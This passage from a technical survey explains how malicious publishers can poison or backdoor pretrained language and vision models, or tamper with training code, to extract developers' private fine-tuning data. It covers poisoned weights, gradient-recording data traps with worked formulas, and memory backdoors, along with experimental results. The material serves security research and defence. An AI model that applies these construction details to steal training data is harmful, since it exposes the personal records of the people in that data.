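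Wen and colleagues used the minus sign for CLIP, a model that matches images with text and that developers often turn into an image classifier. Every target starts with an abnormally high loss. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the targets in the developer's dataset but leaves it high on the others. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this method raised the true positive rate from 18.8% to 50.3%.

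Raising the loss on the targets worked much less well for language models, so the researchers lowered it instead, making the model memorise all the targets before release. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of any target in the developer's data. Its memory of the other targets fades as it learns other text, and the loss on them goes back up.

It isn't clear why language models and vision models need opposite treatment. The first version of the paper suggested that language models have difficulty reaching as high a loss as vision models. The published version suggests instead that the two may memorise differently, and leaves the question to future research.

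An example with invented numbers shows how lowering the loss helps. Suppose the publisher is interested in two similar records, only one of which is in the developer's dataset. The table gives the average loss per token.

| | Member | Non-member | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered model, before fine-tuning | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Untampered model, after fine-tuning | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Poisoned model, before fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
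| Poisoned model, after fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With the untampered model, the member's loss ends up slightly lower than the non-member's, at 2.6, but other non-members that are easy to predict might have a loss of 2.5. A threshold low enough to exclude them would also miss the member. With the poisoned model, a threshold of 0.5 identifies the member and excludes the non-member by a wide margin. Poisoning probably also makes targets differ less in how hard they are to predict, since the model has almost perfectly memorised all of them before fine-tuning.

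### Tests on planted personal records

The main language experiments used GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million weights. To measure leakage, Wen and colleagues planted 1,000 records, called canaries, in a large collection of Wikipedia text. Each canary appeared ten times, and 500 were targets. When the canaries were simple combinations of invented names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, poisoning raised the true positive rate from 24.2% to 96.3%. With more complex records from ai4Privacy, an open dataset of personal information, the rate rose from 4.9% to 87.4%.

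The membership test looks more effective on the untampered ai4Privacy model when measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. The AUC was 0.860 for the untampered model and 0.995 for the poisoned one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Membership was therefore detectable without tampering, but the signal was too weak to support claims about individual records until the model was poisoned.

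A third experiment used hospital notes from the MIMIC-IV database, with canaries linking fake patients to rare diseases. The paper's results table lists GPT-Neo-125M as the model throughout, but the text describes this experiment as using ClinicalBERT, a medical model that learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Poisoning raised the true positive rate from 2.4% to 93.3% in the first version of the paper, and from 56.0% to 91.0% in the published version. The poisoned result hardly changed, but the higher baseline reduces the increase from 39-fold to about 1.6-fold. The measurement is also coarse, because with only 150 canaries, a 1% false positive rate allows at most one false positive.

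Using ten copies of each canary is a more general limitation. Memorisation increases with repetition, and most people's records would probably appear in a fine-tuning set only once or twice. The comparison with the untampered models is still fair because they saw the same ten copies, but the absolute rates are likely to be higher than for records that occur once.

Choosing targets in advance mattered less than the method suggests. The poisoned model also identified 66.4% of members among ai4Privacy records that were not targets. It may have already learned the general form of these records, so the developer's fine-tuning would mainly teach it the details of individual ones. The attack was also stronger with more targets.

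A developer would have had trouble noticing the tampering. After fine-tuning, the poisoned and untampered GPT-Neo models had the same loss on ordinary test text. Across six standard benchmarks, the poisoned model averaged 54.5%, compared with 55.9% for the original.

### Adapters, compression and restricted outputs

The publisher cannot control how the developer fine-tunes or serves the model, so Wen and colleagues repeated the ai4Privacy test under several common setups. The table gives true positive rates, in per cent, at a 1% false positive rate.

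| Developer's choice | Untampered | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.9 | 87.4 |
| Full fine-tuning with random noise added to word representations | 4.8 | 72.5 |
| LoRA | 2.0 | 32.6 |
| LoRA with 8-bit training | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| LoRA with 4-bit training | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits after training | 4.9 | 69.6 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits after training | 4.5 | 15.0 |
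| Service reveals only the five most likely tokens' probabilities | 2.8 | 44.8 |
| Service watermarks its text | 4.8 | 71.3 |

LoRA gave much more protection here than against the secret-instruction attack, where it barely changed the leak. Combining LoRA with low-precision training almost eliminated the publisher's advantage at this strict threshold. But the AUC for 8-bit training was 0.837, compared with 0.605 without poisoning, so the attacker still learned something.

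These arrangements increase the model's loss on ordinary text. For the untampered model, the loss was 3.19 after full fine-tuning, 3.31 with LoRA and 3.36 with 4-bit LoRA. Compressing the finished weights to four bits raised it to 3.58.

A service that returned only text, without probabilities, would block the loss test. Returning only the top five probabilities helped less. It roughly halved the true positive rate, and Wen and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing values with repeated queries.

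They also looked for signs of membership other than the loss, with little success. In one experiment, they fine-tuned pairs of models that differed in a single record and looked for weights that changed a lot only when the target record was present. Each pair had one to two million such weights, but fewer than 50 were the same across seven pairs, and none of those recurred when they changed the comparison record. They concluded that this method would work only if the attacker controlled the randomness in the victim's training.

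### Unlearning noisy copies

A potential weakness of the plus-sign attack is that it makes the model memorise non-members as well as members. If the poisoned non-member in the invented example had risen only to 0.3 during fine-tuning, the gap would have been 0.2, smaller than with the untampered model. When Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the attack on Llama2-7B in *Forget to Flourish*, members and non-members both ended up with a low loss and remained hard to tell apart.

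Rashid and colleagues' alternative raises the loss on damaged copies of the records instead of the records themselves. They took the idea from data augmentation, a standard technique in which developers train a model on slightly altered copies of each example so that it learns what the copies have in common and relies less on exact wording. The researchers reasoned that training in the opposite direction on altered copies would make the model more likely to overfit the exact wording later.

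The publisher makes noisy copies $D'$ of the suspected records by inserting, deleting and changing some characters or words. It then reverses the usual training step, moving the weights in the direction that increases the loss:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(D';\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(D^*;\theta')\le c.$$

Here $D^*$ is a sample of ordinary text and $c$ is a limit on how badly the model may predict it. Without that limit, raising the loss could ruin the model. Researchers call this kind of training unlearning because it is usually used to make a model forget something, and they call it bounded unlearning when it includes such a limit.

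Rashid and colleagues found that members' losses fell further during fine-tuning from the poisoned weights than from untampered ones, and that the gap between members and non-members widened. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. With character changes, the attack worked best at a noise level of 30% and weakened at higher levels, which they attribute to the copies no longer resembling the originals.

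For data extraction, the publisher knows only the beginning of each record, by default the first 20%. The publisher attaches a false ending, makes the model unlearn the combination, and later gives the fine-tuned model the real beginning to complete. False endings written by the pretrained model worked better than random words. This version needs only the model's output text, so hiding the probabilities doesn't stop it.

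Rashid and colleagues tested membership inference on 500 members and 500 non-members, and extraction on 500 training records. The texts were either news abstracts or ai4Privacy records mixed into Wikipedia text. The table's membership columns give the true positive rate, in per cent, at a 1% false positive rate for the character-noise version. The extraction columns count the records completed correctly, using endings written by the model.

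| Model and fine-tuning | Text | Membership, untampered | Membership, poisoned | Extracted, untampered | Extracted, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, full | News | 8.2 | 24.0 | 93 | 177 |
| Llama2-7B, full | Personal data | 19.2 | 56.6 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, full | News | 6.0 | 9.6 | 79 | 120 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, full | Personal data | 24.2 | 51.2 | 42 | 103 |
| Llama2-7B, LoRA | News | 5.2 | 6.4 | 6 | 18 |
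| Llama2-7B, LoRA | Personal data | 7.4 | 7.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B, 4-bit LoRA | News | 5.2 | 6.6 | 5 | 17 |
| Llama2-7B, 4-bit LoRA | Personal data | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |

With full fine-tuning, poisoning increased the number of extracted records by 1.5 to 4 times. LoRA again prevented most of the leakage, and the attacker could extract almost no personal data. Attackers who knew more of each record extracted far more. Given the first half of each text instead of the first fifth, the poisoned Llama model completed 326 news abstracts and 72 personal records. Repeating records increased leakage even more than providing a longer opening.

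The membership figures depend on choosing the right test. The news rows use the plain loss, while the personal-data rows use the difference between the record's loss under the fine-tuned model and its loss under the original pretrained model. On news, the second test identified only 2.4% of members with the poisoned Llama model, a tenth of what the plain loss found. An attacker who couldn't check the answers would have to guess which test to use.

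Rashid and colleagues describe the effect on the model's general quality as negligible, and in most settings it was. The exception was the Llama model fully fine-tuned on personal data. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, rose by about 20%, from 9.15 to 11.02. A developer with no untampered version for comparison might not have recognised this as a problem.

Their criticism of the earlier attack has some merit but rests on limited evidence. When they ran Wen and colleagues' attack against Llama2-7B on news abstracts, it identified 9.6% of members, compared with 8.2% for the untampered model and 24.0% for their own method. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.795 to 0.766. But they report figures for only one model and one type of text, and news abstracts are very different from short personal records repeated ten times. The result shows that the plus-sign attack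 can fail, but it doesn't overturn the large increases that Wen and colleagues measured on their own canaries.

### Preparing a model without knowing the records

Both methods start from records, or parts of records, that the publisher already has. In *PreCurious*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead assumed that the publisher has none of the developer's records, only similar data such as other emails or medical papers. In the basic version of their attack, the publisher fully fine-tunes the model on this similar data before releasing it.

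The attack works because fine-tuning has two phases. The model first learns what the documents have in common, which lowers its loss on both members and non-members. Later, it has little left to learn except the details of particular training examples, so only its loss on members keeps falling. If the publisher has already taken the model through the first phase, the model mostly memorises training examples during the developer's fine-tuning.

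To test for membership, the publisher compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model:

$$s(x)=\ell(x;\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}})-\ell(x;\theta_{\text{reference}}).$$

A strongly negative score suggests that $x$ was in the private data. Subtracting the second loss corrects for records that are easy to predict anyway. The released starting model was about the best reference the publisher could choose.

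Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests on the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, and fine-tuned it for 20 passes through the data. When they fine-tuned with an adapter, the attack raised the true positive rate at 1% false positives from 8.5% to 16.2% on Enron emails, from 11.5% to 92.3% on medical papers and from 16.6% to 96.9% on a collection of financial text. The comparison with untampered weights also used a reference model trained on similar data, so the increase comes from the starting weights and not just from a better test.

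LoRA offered much less protection here than in the other two studies. The share of members identified rose from 3.1% to 17.4% on Enron and from 36.7% to 98.0% on the financial text. The 20 training passes may be part of the reason, since Rashid and colleagues trained for at most five.

Without a reference model, the advantage almost disappeared. On Enron with an adapter, the plain loss test had an AUC of 0.550 for the untampered model and 0.553 for one given a single pass of preparation. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the larger increase as a risk specifically from the publisher. But the starting model can be downloaded publicly, so anyone who knew which one the developer used could presumably make the same comparison.

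Even an unpoisoned starting model helps an attacker in this way. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested membership inference on LoRA models with no tampering, using the public pretrained model as an additional source of information, and reached an AUC of 0.775 under cautious fine-tuning settings. Part of the exposure therefore comes from fine-tuning a public model, whoever published it.

A malicious publisher needs a different method against developers who stop training once the model is good enough, rather than after a fixed number of passes over the data. A well-prepared model would reach that point in fewer passes. Liu and colleagues therefore weakened the model so that the developer would have to train longer, which gives each private record more influence on the weights. This could increase leakage at the same final quality, but it worked best when the publisher knew which type of adapter the developer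 would use. The publisher can influence that choice by recommending settings in the model's documentation.

Wen et al. and Rashid et al. both criticise *PreCurious* for assuming too much about how the developer fine-tunes. The criticism is fair for the more specialised versions, but the basic one doesn't require that knowledge. Its assumption about data is more demanding, because by default the publisher had as much similar text as the developer had private text, drawn at random from the same collection. A publisher could find plenty of ordinary business emails, but getting thousands of letters in one hospital's style would be harder.

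The similar data doesn't have to overlap with the private records word for word. The attack still worked when the researchers removed passages that appeared in both, and it worked better with the remaining passages than with the shared ones alone. Removing repeated passages from the developer's data reduced the leak, but even after heavy removal, the poisoned model leaked more than an untampered model did with no passages removed.

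This kind of preparation is also hard to distinguish from a legitimate service. Many publishers release models already adapted to medicine or finance, and the prepared GPT-2 ended up better at predicting new Enron emails than the untampered one, with a perplexity of 17.2 instead of 19.8. A membership test on the starting model is not useful, because that model has not been trained on the private records.

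Poisoned starting weights, like the secret-instruction attack, may not expose random strings such as access keys. Li and colleagues, in their study of tampered model code, say this is because such attacks rely on what ordinary training happens to store. Differential privacy also weakened the attacks of both Rashid and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, though it didn't stop every leak.

### Evidence on newer models

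Nearly all the evidence comes from models that were small or old even when the studies appeared. Wen and colleagues tested models with up to 2.7 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 774 million. The largest model in the three studies, Llama2-7B, dates from 2023. In Wen and colleagues' tests, larger models generally memorised more of the fine-tuning data, which would help the attacker, though OPT-350M was an exception.

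In their 2026 survey of fine-tuning attacks, Li and colleagues write that it is still unverified whether Wen and colleagues' method works on larger models. They did not include it in their own experiments on newer models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, but they did test a different attack on starting weights, which edits a few layers to plant an ordinary trigger. That attack had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2. On the newer models, which had between one and four billion weights, it never succeeded more than 40% of the time and had almost no effect in three of six tests. Privacy poisoning retrains the model more broadly, so the failure may not carry over. Still, the result makes the high rates on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo an uncertain guide to the models that developers fine-tune now.

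## Weights built to store individual training examples

Poisoned starting weights make a model memorise more, but the attacker still has to infer the training data from the model's predictions. A publisher can also build units into the network that copy individual training examples into their own weights. Feng and Tramèr call these units data traps in *Privacy Backdoors: Stealing Data with Corrupted Pretrained Models* (2024). They planted some in BERT, a 2018 text model that developers often turn into a classifier, and fine-tuned it on short questions. They could then read several questions almost word for word from the finished weights.

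A private example activates a data trap by passing through the network during the victim's training. The trap needs no trigger phrase, and the publisher doesn't have to know the example beforehand.

### Reading an example from its gradient

The idea comes from attacks on federated learning, in which a central server trains a shared model without collecting its users' data. The server sends the model to each user's device, which computes an update from local data and sends back only that update. Hospitals and makers of phone keyboards have used federated learning because the data stays where it is.

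The updates can still give the records away. Consider a single unit that multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$, adds a bias $b$, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b).$$

Suppose the input activates the unit, and let $g = \partial \ell/\partial h$ be the rate at which the training loss changes with the unit's output. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_w \ell = g\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = g.$$

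Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives $x$ exactly. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) traces this observation to Phong and colleagues (2017).

The division recovers only one input at a time. Training normally combines the gradients of a whole batch, so the division gives a blend of every input that activated the unit. To separate them, Fowl and colleagues added a layer in which every unit measures the same quantity, such as an image's brightness, but starts responding at a different level. Suppose three images have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and two units respond above 0.4 and above 0.6. The first unit's gradient combines the images with brightness 0.5 and 0.8, and the second unit's gradient contains only the 0.8 image. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves the image with brightness 0.5.

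With 128 of these units in front of an image classifier, the server recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly. In another test, it recovered one photograph from an update that combined 16,384 of them. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) showed that a server could do something similar by changing only the weights of existing layers. From batches of 100, the server recovered more than half of the photographs and more than 65% of film reviews without errors.

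Longer text is harder to recover from a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, because much of the network processes each token separately. The server could end up with words from many sentences and no way to tell which belong together. *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) got around this by altering attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so that it adds the same tag to every token in a sentence. By combining these tags with the position information that transformers already use, the attack could reassemble text from updates covering thousands of tokens, including updates from GPT-2.

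### Recording one example and shutting down

A federated server receives each update soon after the user's device computes it, but a model publisher hands over the weights once and sees nothing more until fine-tuning is over, perhaps thousands of updates later. Training on later examples would normally have overwritten anything a unit recorded early on by then.

The traps that Feng and Tramèr designed avoid this because each records one example and then stops responding. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the publisher gives a unit the weights $(0.2, 0.4)$ and the bias $-0.3$. The private example $x = (0.2, 0.7)$ produces $0.04 + 0.28 - 0.3 = 0.02$, which is just enough to activate the unit. If the gradient $g$ is 5 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, the update is as follows.

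| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| Change | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.50 |
| After the update | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.80 |

After fine-tuning, the publisher subtracts the original weights and bias from the final ones and divides the weight changes by the bias change. This gives $(-0.10, -0.35)/(-0.50) = (0.2, 0.7)$, the private example. The publisher doesn't need to know the gradient or the learning rate, because both cancel out.

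The same update shuts the unit. Even the largest possible input, $(1, 1)$, now produces $0.10 + 0.05 - 0.80 = -0.65$, so the unit outputs zero whatever comes in. An inactive unit has a gradient of zero, so later examples leave its weights alone. In general, for any later input $x'$, the sum inside the ReLU becomes

$$w'\cdot x' + b' = (w\cdot x' + b) - \eta g\,(x\cdot x' + 1).$$

If no input is negative, the last bracket is at least 1, so the sum falls by at least $\eta g$ for every input. The trap shuts permanently if $\eta g$ exceeds the highest sum the unit could previously reach. In the example, that highest sum was 0.3 and $\eta g$ is 0.5.

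### When a trap fails

The unit shuts off after recording an example only if $g$ is positive. If $g$ had been −5 in the numerical example, the weights would have risen to $(0.30, 0.75)$ and the bias to 0.20. The unit would then respond to every input, and training would add later examples to the one it had recorded.

To make $g$ large and positive, Feng and Tramèr amplify the unit's output and connect it to the classifier's final layer. When an example activates the trap, the amplified signal drowns out the rest of the network. The model then confidently chooses whichever class $j$ has the largest weight $v_j$ on that signal. If the correct class is $y$ and the amplification is $a$,

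$$g \approx a\,(v_j - v_y).$$

This is positive whenever the chosen class is wrong, because $v_j$ is the largest weight. A stronger signal would make the model more confident in its mistake and raise the loss, so training reduces the signal.

The victim usually initializes the final layer randomly before fine-tuning, so with $C$ classes the forced answer is correct about once in $C$ times, and the trap then fails. The failure rate is 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with ImageNet's thousand. (One sentence in the paper gives the rate as $1 - 1/C$, a misprint that contradicts the paper's own derivation.) A publisher who releases a complete classifier can also choose the final layer and avoid most of these failures.

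A trap can also fail if two examples in the same batch activate it, because it then stores a blend of both. To test this design, Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps in a small network and trained it on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They set each trap so that about ten of the pictures could activate it and it would record the first to appear. With batches of 64, the chance that another of the ten is in the same batch is only about 6%. Most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals.

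They set these activation levels using the fine-tuning data itself, which a real publisher couldn't do. They argue that similar public data would be good enough because the acceptable range is wide, and they chose loose settings to imitate this.

### Building traps into a transformer

A single trap in a transformer would capture only one token, so Feng and Tramèr build families of traps to capture a whole input. Borrowing the idea of a shared tag from *Decepticons*, they use the first attention layer to tag every token with an average of the whole input. Each token also carries a code for its position. Each trap in a family responds to the token in a different position, but only if the tag resembles a pattern that the publisher chose for that family. The traps in a family share one output signal, so they all receive the same gradient and shut together.

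That signal has to pass through the whole network to reach the classifier, because the gradient that records the example returns along the same path. BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, called features. The publisher keeps 512 of them for the model's ordinary work and reserves the other 256 for the traps' inputs and signals.

Layer normalisation interferes with this separation. It subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides them by their standard deviation, so a strong trap signal shrinks the ordinary features and weakens the gradient during backpropagation. Adding a large constant $K$ to some of the features solves this. If half of them receive it, the standard deviation is about $K/2$ for any input. The layer then applies a nearly fixed scale, which its adjustable weights can undo.

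Many transformers also replace ReLU with the activation function GELU, defined as $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. GELU behaves almost exactly like ReLU when $z$ is far from zero, but it never becomes completely flat, so a shut trap keeps picking up traces of later examples. Its slope can also fall to about −0.13, which reverses the gradient and can open a trap further. Feng and Tramèr enlarge the traps' inputs to keep them far from zero, and they damp weak outputs in the following layer.

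The construction is fragile because the victim's training changes the tampered weights, and a trap that stays open can produce gradients large enough to ruin the ordinary features. To reduce the risk, the researchers used fewer families than classes. With 16 families and 50 classes, the chance of all of them shutting would be about 72% if failures were independent. The reported results come only from runs in which the model kept working, so they don't measure how often the attack would succeed from start to finish.

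### What the traps recovered

For the text experiment, Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned the tampered BERT on TREC-50, a set of about 5,500 short questions in 50 categories. One run produced 16 outputs, 13 of which contained a complete training question, apart from differences in punctuation. One of these questions was "where does the santa fe trail begin and end?" Another output contained a question about what causes rust, followed by the word "antarctica". Short questions leave the traps for later positions open, and these traps then capture words from other sentences. One output mixed several questions together.

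Thirteen questions are only about 0.25% of the training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues' secret-instruction attack recovered up to 76.3% of the private queries in its best realistic test. But a trap doesn't rely on ordinary memorisation. A record needs to appear only once in training, and the trap stores each token's features whether or not the token was predictable. In principle, it should capture a random access key as readily as a question, although the experiments didn't include any such keys.

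The image experiment used a vision transformer (ViT), which divides each picture into 49 patches and treats them as tokens. The model had room to store only 64 grey pixels from each patch, so a colour photograph 224 pixels wide came back as a grey one 56 pixels wide. The photographs were still recognisable, though the brightness varied from patch to patch. In a separate test on a simpler network, the researchers set the traps' weights to match sample pictures, and the traps captured pictures that resembled the samples. A publisher could therefore aim traps at a particular kind of record.

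The tampered BERT classified 78% of the TREC-50 test questions correctly. The tampered ViT scored 83% on Caltech 101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, compared with 95.0% for the original. Cutting down the original model to make room for the traps lowered its accuracy to 91.3%, and the traps caused the rest of the drop. A developer who knew how well the original model performed would probably notice a loss of 12 percentage points. Feng and Tramèr suggest that a publisher could hide the loss by tampering with a larger, more capable model.

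### What an attacker can learn from queries

Reading a trap directly requires white-box access, which the publisher gets if the developer shares the fine-tuned weights. With only black-box access, a publisher can still use a different backdoor to test whether one chosen record was in the training data. The publisher reserves a unit $h_1$ just before the final layer and arranges for it to be large on that record and zero on every other input. The weight $u_j$ from this unit to class $j$ has the gradient

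$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_j} = h_1\,(s_j - y_j),$$

where $s_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

These weights change every time the record comes up in training and otherwise stay fixed, because $h_1$ is zero for every other record. The publisher submits the record to the model before and after fine-tuning and compares the scores for each class. A clear change means the record was in the training data.

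This gives perfect membership inference, whereas the attack using Wen and colleagues' poisoned weights identified 87.4% of members and misclassified 1% of non-members as members. The result is perfect only if no other training example activates the unit. The publisher must also choose the record before releasing the model, and the service must return scores. Feng and Tramèr tested reserved units in an image classifier with most layers frozen, and showed there that DP-SGD can leak nearly as much as its mathematical guarantee allows.

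Black-box access can also reveal an example the publisher has never seen, but so far only in a small network. The attacker sets every input value except one to zero and raises or lowers the remaining value until the output starts to change. This happens at $-b/w_i$, where $b$ is the unit's bias and $w_i$ is its weight on that value. In the worked example above, the shut unit would start responding again at 8 for one input and at 16 for the other. Repeating the search for every input gives all the weights relative to the bias. If the recorded update is much larger than the original weights, these ratios are close to the private example.

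Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10 picture this way, pixel by pixel, with fewer than 10,000 queries, or about three for each of the picture's 3,072 numbers. But the attacker must see the model's numerical outputs and be able to enter any values, including ones far outside the normal range. A language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so this search would not carry over directly.

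### Text generators and LoRA

In their transformer experiments, Feng and Tramèr tested only classifiers whose developers fine-tune every weight with plain gradient descent. They left LoRA to future work and did not build traps for models that generate text.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, extended the approach to text generators, but in federated learning. Their server supplies an adapter with a row of memorising units that each respond only to a narrow range of values. The user's device goes through its examples once, so if each unit responds to at most one example, nothing overwrites the record and the unit doesn't have to shut itself down. Each unit also takes in all the tokens of an example together, so families of traps aren't needed.

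In the main tests, a device held 800 examples and the adapter had 2,000 memorising units. The attack recovered between 53% and 80% of the examples from BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B, although the paper's abstract says 59% to 79%. The server needs data similar to the device's to set the ranges. When it prepared for medical questions using general questions based on Wikipedia, it recovered only 24.5% of the examples from GPT-2 with plain gradient descent.

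The accuracy of the recovered text depended on the training method. Plain gradient descent gave nearly exact copies, with an average similarity in meaning of at least 0.94 out of 1. With AdamW, a more common method for language models, the average ranged from 0.52 to 0.93. The first AdamW update moves each weight by roughly the same amount, so it preserves little more than whether the gradient pushes each weight up or down. In the worked example above, both weights and the bias would fall by the same amount, and the ratio would give $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0.2, 0.7)$. With dozens of features per token, these directions apparently often suffice to identify the right word or a similar one.

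These errors matter for private records. In one hospital note from Shi and colleagues, most of the diagnoses and drug names stayed intact under AdamW, but the date and time of the patient's death were garbled. When they used a language model to clean up the text, it changed the time of death from 2:20 p.m. to 7:20 a.m.

The adapter is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It adds the same number to all of a token's features, and layer normalisation removes this shift when it subtracts the mean. GPT-2's accuracy at sorting news stories stayed within about one percentage point of its normal level. However, Llama and Qwen models use normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, so the proof that the shift cancels out doesn't cover them.

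The attack worked about as well when the rest of the model used LoRA, including on models with seven and eight billion weights. But the memorising layer can't be a LoRA layer. LoRA changes every unit in a layer by mixing the same few patterns, eight in these tests, so it can't store hundreds of unrelated records separately. The user therefore has to accept a special adapter with an unusual activation function.

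LoRA gives a server less information if the server has not tampered with the model. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), attackers who saw only LoRA gradients could reconstruct low-resolution images but not high-resolution ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) also found that LoRA reduces the information available to an attacker who reconstructs images from gradients.

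Tampering can overcome at least some of this protection. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack in which the server alters both the pretrained model and the LoRA matrices so that their gradients contain the user's data. The attack works on text and images. But as in Shi and colleagues' attack, the server receives updates during training. Neither paper tests whether a trap in a downloaded text generator would keep its stored example through a full LoRA fine-tuning run.

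## Tampered training and model code that stores secrets for later retrieval

Tampered code gives an attacker more control over which data is stolen than tampered weights do, because the code runs alongside the private data during training. A data trap in the weights records whichever example happens to activate it. Tampered code can search each batch for anything that looks like a card number, create a training example that pairs the number with a label the attacker can work out later, and repeat that example until the model has learned it.

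Malicious training code can take secrets straight from the victim's data and make them training targets, so its author doesn't need to know them beforehand, unlike an attacker who can only poison data. If the training machine is isolated, the code can't send the secrets out, so it has to hide them in the trained model.

### Hiding training data in a classifier

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) consider a scenario in which a company trains a classifier with someone else's code on a machine the code's author can't contact. The company checks that the classifier is accurate, then either publishes the weights or lets customers query it.

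If the company publishes the weights, the code can write data into them directly. Song and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic. Each of its 2.6 million weights was stored as 32 binary digits. The first few digits set the weight's sign and rough size, and the rest add fine detail that the classifier hardly needs. The researchers overwrote the last 22 digits of each weight with compressed training text. This could change a weight of 0.53 to anything between 0.5 and 0.75, yet the classifier sorted 80.60% of test posts correctly, compared with 80.58% for a normal one. The weights held about 57 million digits of compressed text, equivalent to 70% of the training set.

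Another method stores one binary digit in the sign of each weight, with positive for 1 and negative for 0. The code adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$P = \frac{\lambda}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\max(0,\,-\theta_i s_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the digit that weight $\theta_i$ should store. If the digit calls for a positive weight and the weight is −0.3, it adds 0.3 to the sum. At +0.3 it adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the weights towards the right signs while the model learns its main task. A classifier that labelled faces as male or female stored 25 photographs almost perfectly this way, with no loss of accuracy. Text came back less reliably, because each word took 17 digits and a single wrong one produced a different word.

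If customers can only query the classifier, the code adds artificial inputs to the training data and encodes the private data in their labels. The attacker can later generate the same inputs, submit them and read the labels back. Song and colleagues recovered 17 face photographs this way from a classifier that answered only "male" or "female". Each photograph had 2,500 pixels in 16 shades of grey, and each pixel took four answers to recover, so one face required 10,000 queries. The attack needed 170,000 artificial inputs, about three times the number of real photographs, and accuracy fell from 97.44% to 96.94%. A developer who watched the size of the training set or the length of training might have noticed the attack.

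Song and colleagues tested only classifiers. A text generator can return a whole record in response to one query, which makes retrieval much cheaper.

### A numbered trigger for each record

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor with thousands of triggers, each of which returns one stored piece of training data. An attacker needs only to query the model to retrieve the data. An earlier method by Amit, Levy and Mirsky trained networks to store chosen samples and return them when run in reverse, which requires access to the weights.

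The attacker chooses a function $G$ that turns a record's number $i$ into a trigger. Tampered training code then teaches the model $f_\theta$ to return the record $d_i$ in response:

$$f_\theta(G(i)) \approx d_i.$$

To make the model memorize the records, the code adds a second term to the loss that measures how badly the model reproduces them. The attacker doesn't need to see the records or receive a list of triggers from the training machine, because anyone who knows $G$ can work through the numbers in order.

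Luzon and colleagues used an image classifier's scores as pixels. A classifier with 100 classes gives 100 scores, enough for a 10-by-10 patch in one colour, and 27 queries return a small colour photograph. A vision transformer stored 5,000 photographs from the 100-class collection CIFAR-100, and the retrieved copies had an average similarity to the originals of 0.915 out of 1. The model's accuracy was 62.2%, compared with 71.4% without the backdoor. A model that marks regions in brain scans stored its entire training set of about 3,000 images with a smaller loss of performance, probably because it already produces images as output.

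The language-model test used Flan-T5-large, which has 783 million weights. Luzon and colleagues fine-tuned it with a tampered training library that added the backdoor examples to every batch. The results depended heavily on the data:

| Private data | Records stored | Measure of success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises | 1,000 | Code does the same thing as the original | 97.0% |
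| Programming exercises | 10,000 | Code does the same thing as the original | 96.0% |
| General instructions | 1,000 | Nearly identical in meaning | 20.3% |
| General instructions | 5,000 | Nearly identical in meaning | 27.1% |

A separate language model, GPT-4o, judged the programming results. Even under a much looser test of similarity, the tampered model returned only 37.4% of the 5,000 general records. When it stored 10,000 records, its success rate at ordinary programming tasks fell from 31% to 28%.

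Neither measure requires the model to return the original words. The abstract of the 2026 version describes recovery as exact, but the 2024 results don't establish that for text. Luzon and colleagues also reported in their 2026 conference slides that success with language models falls as the attacker stores more records, a pattern that hardly appears in the 2024 figures.

The published version focuses on federated learning in which a malicious server sends altered training code to the participants. Luzon and colleagues report that the server can recover thousands of records from the models they return, and a participant's whole dataset over several rounds. Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, studied malicious training code with a narrower aim, making it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data.

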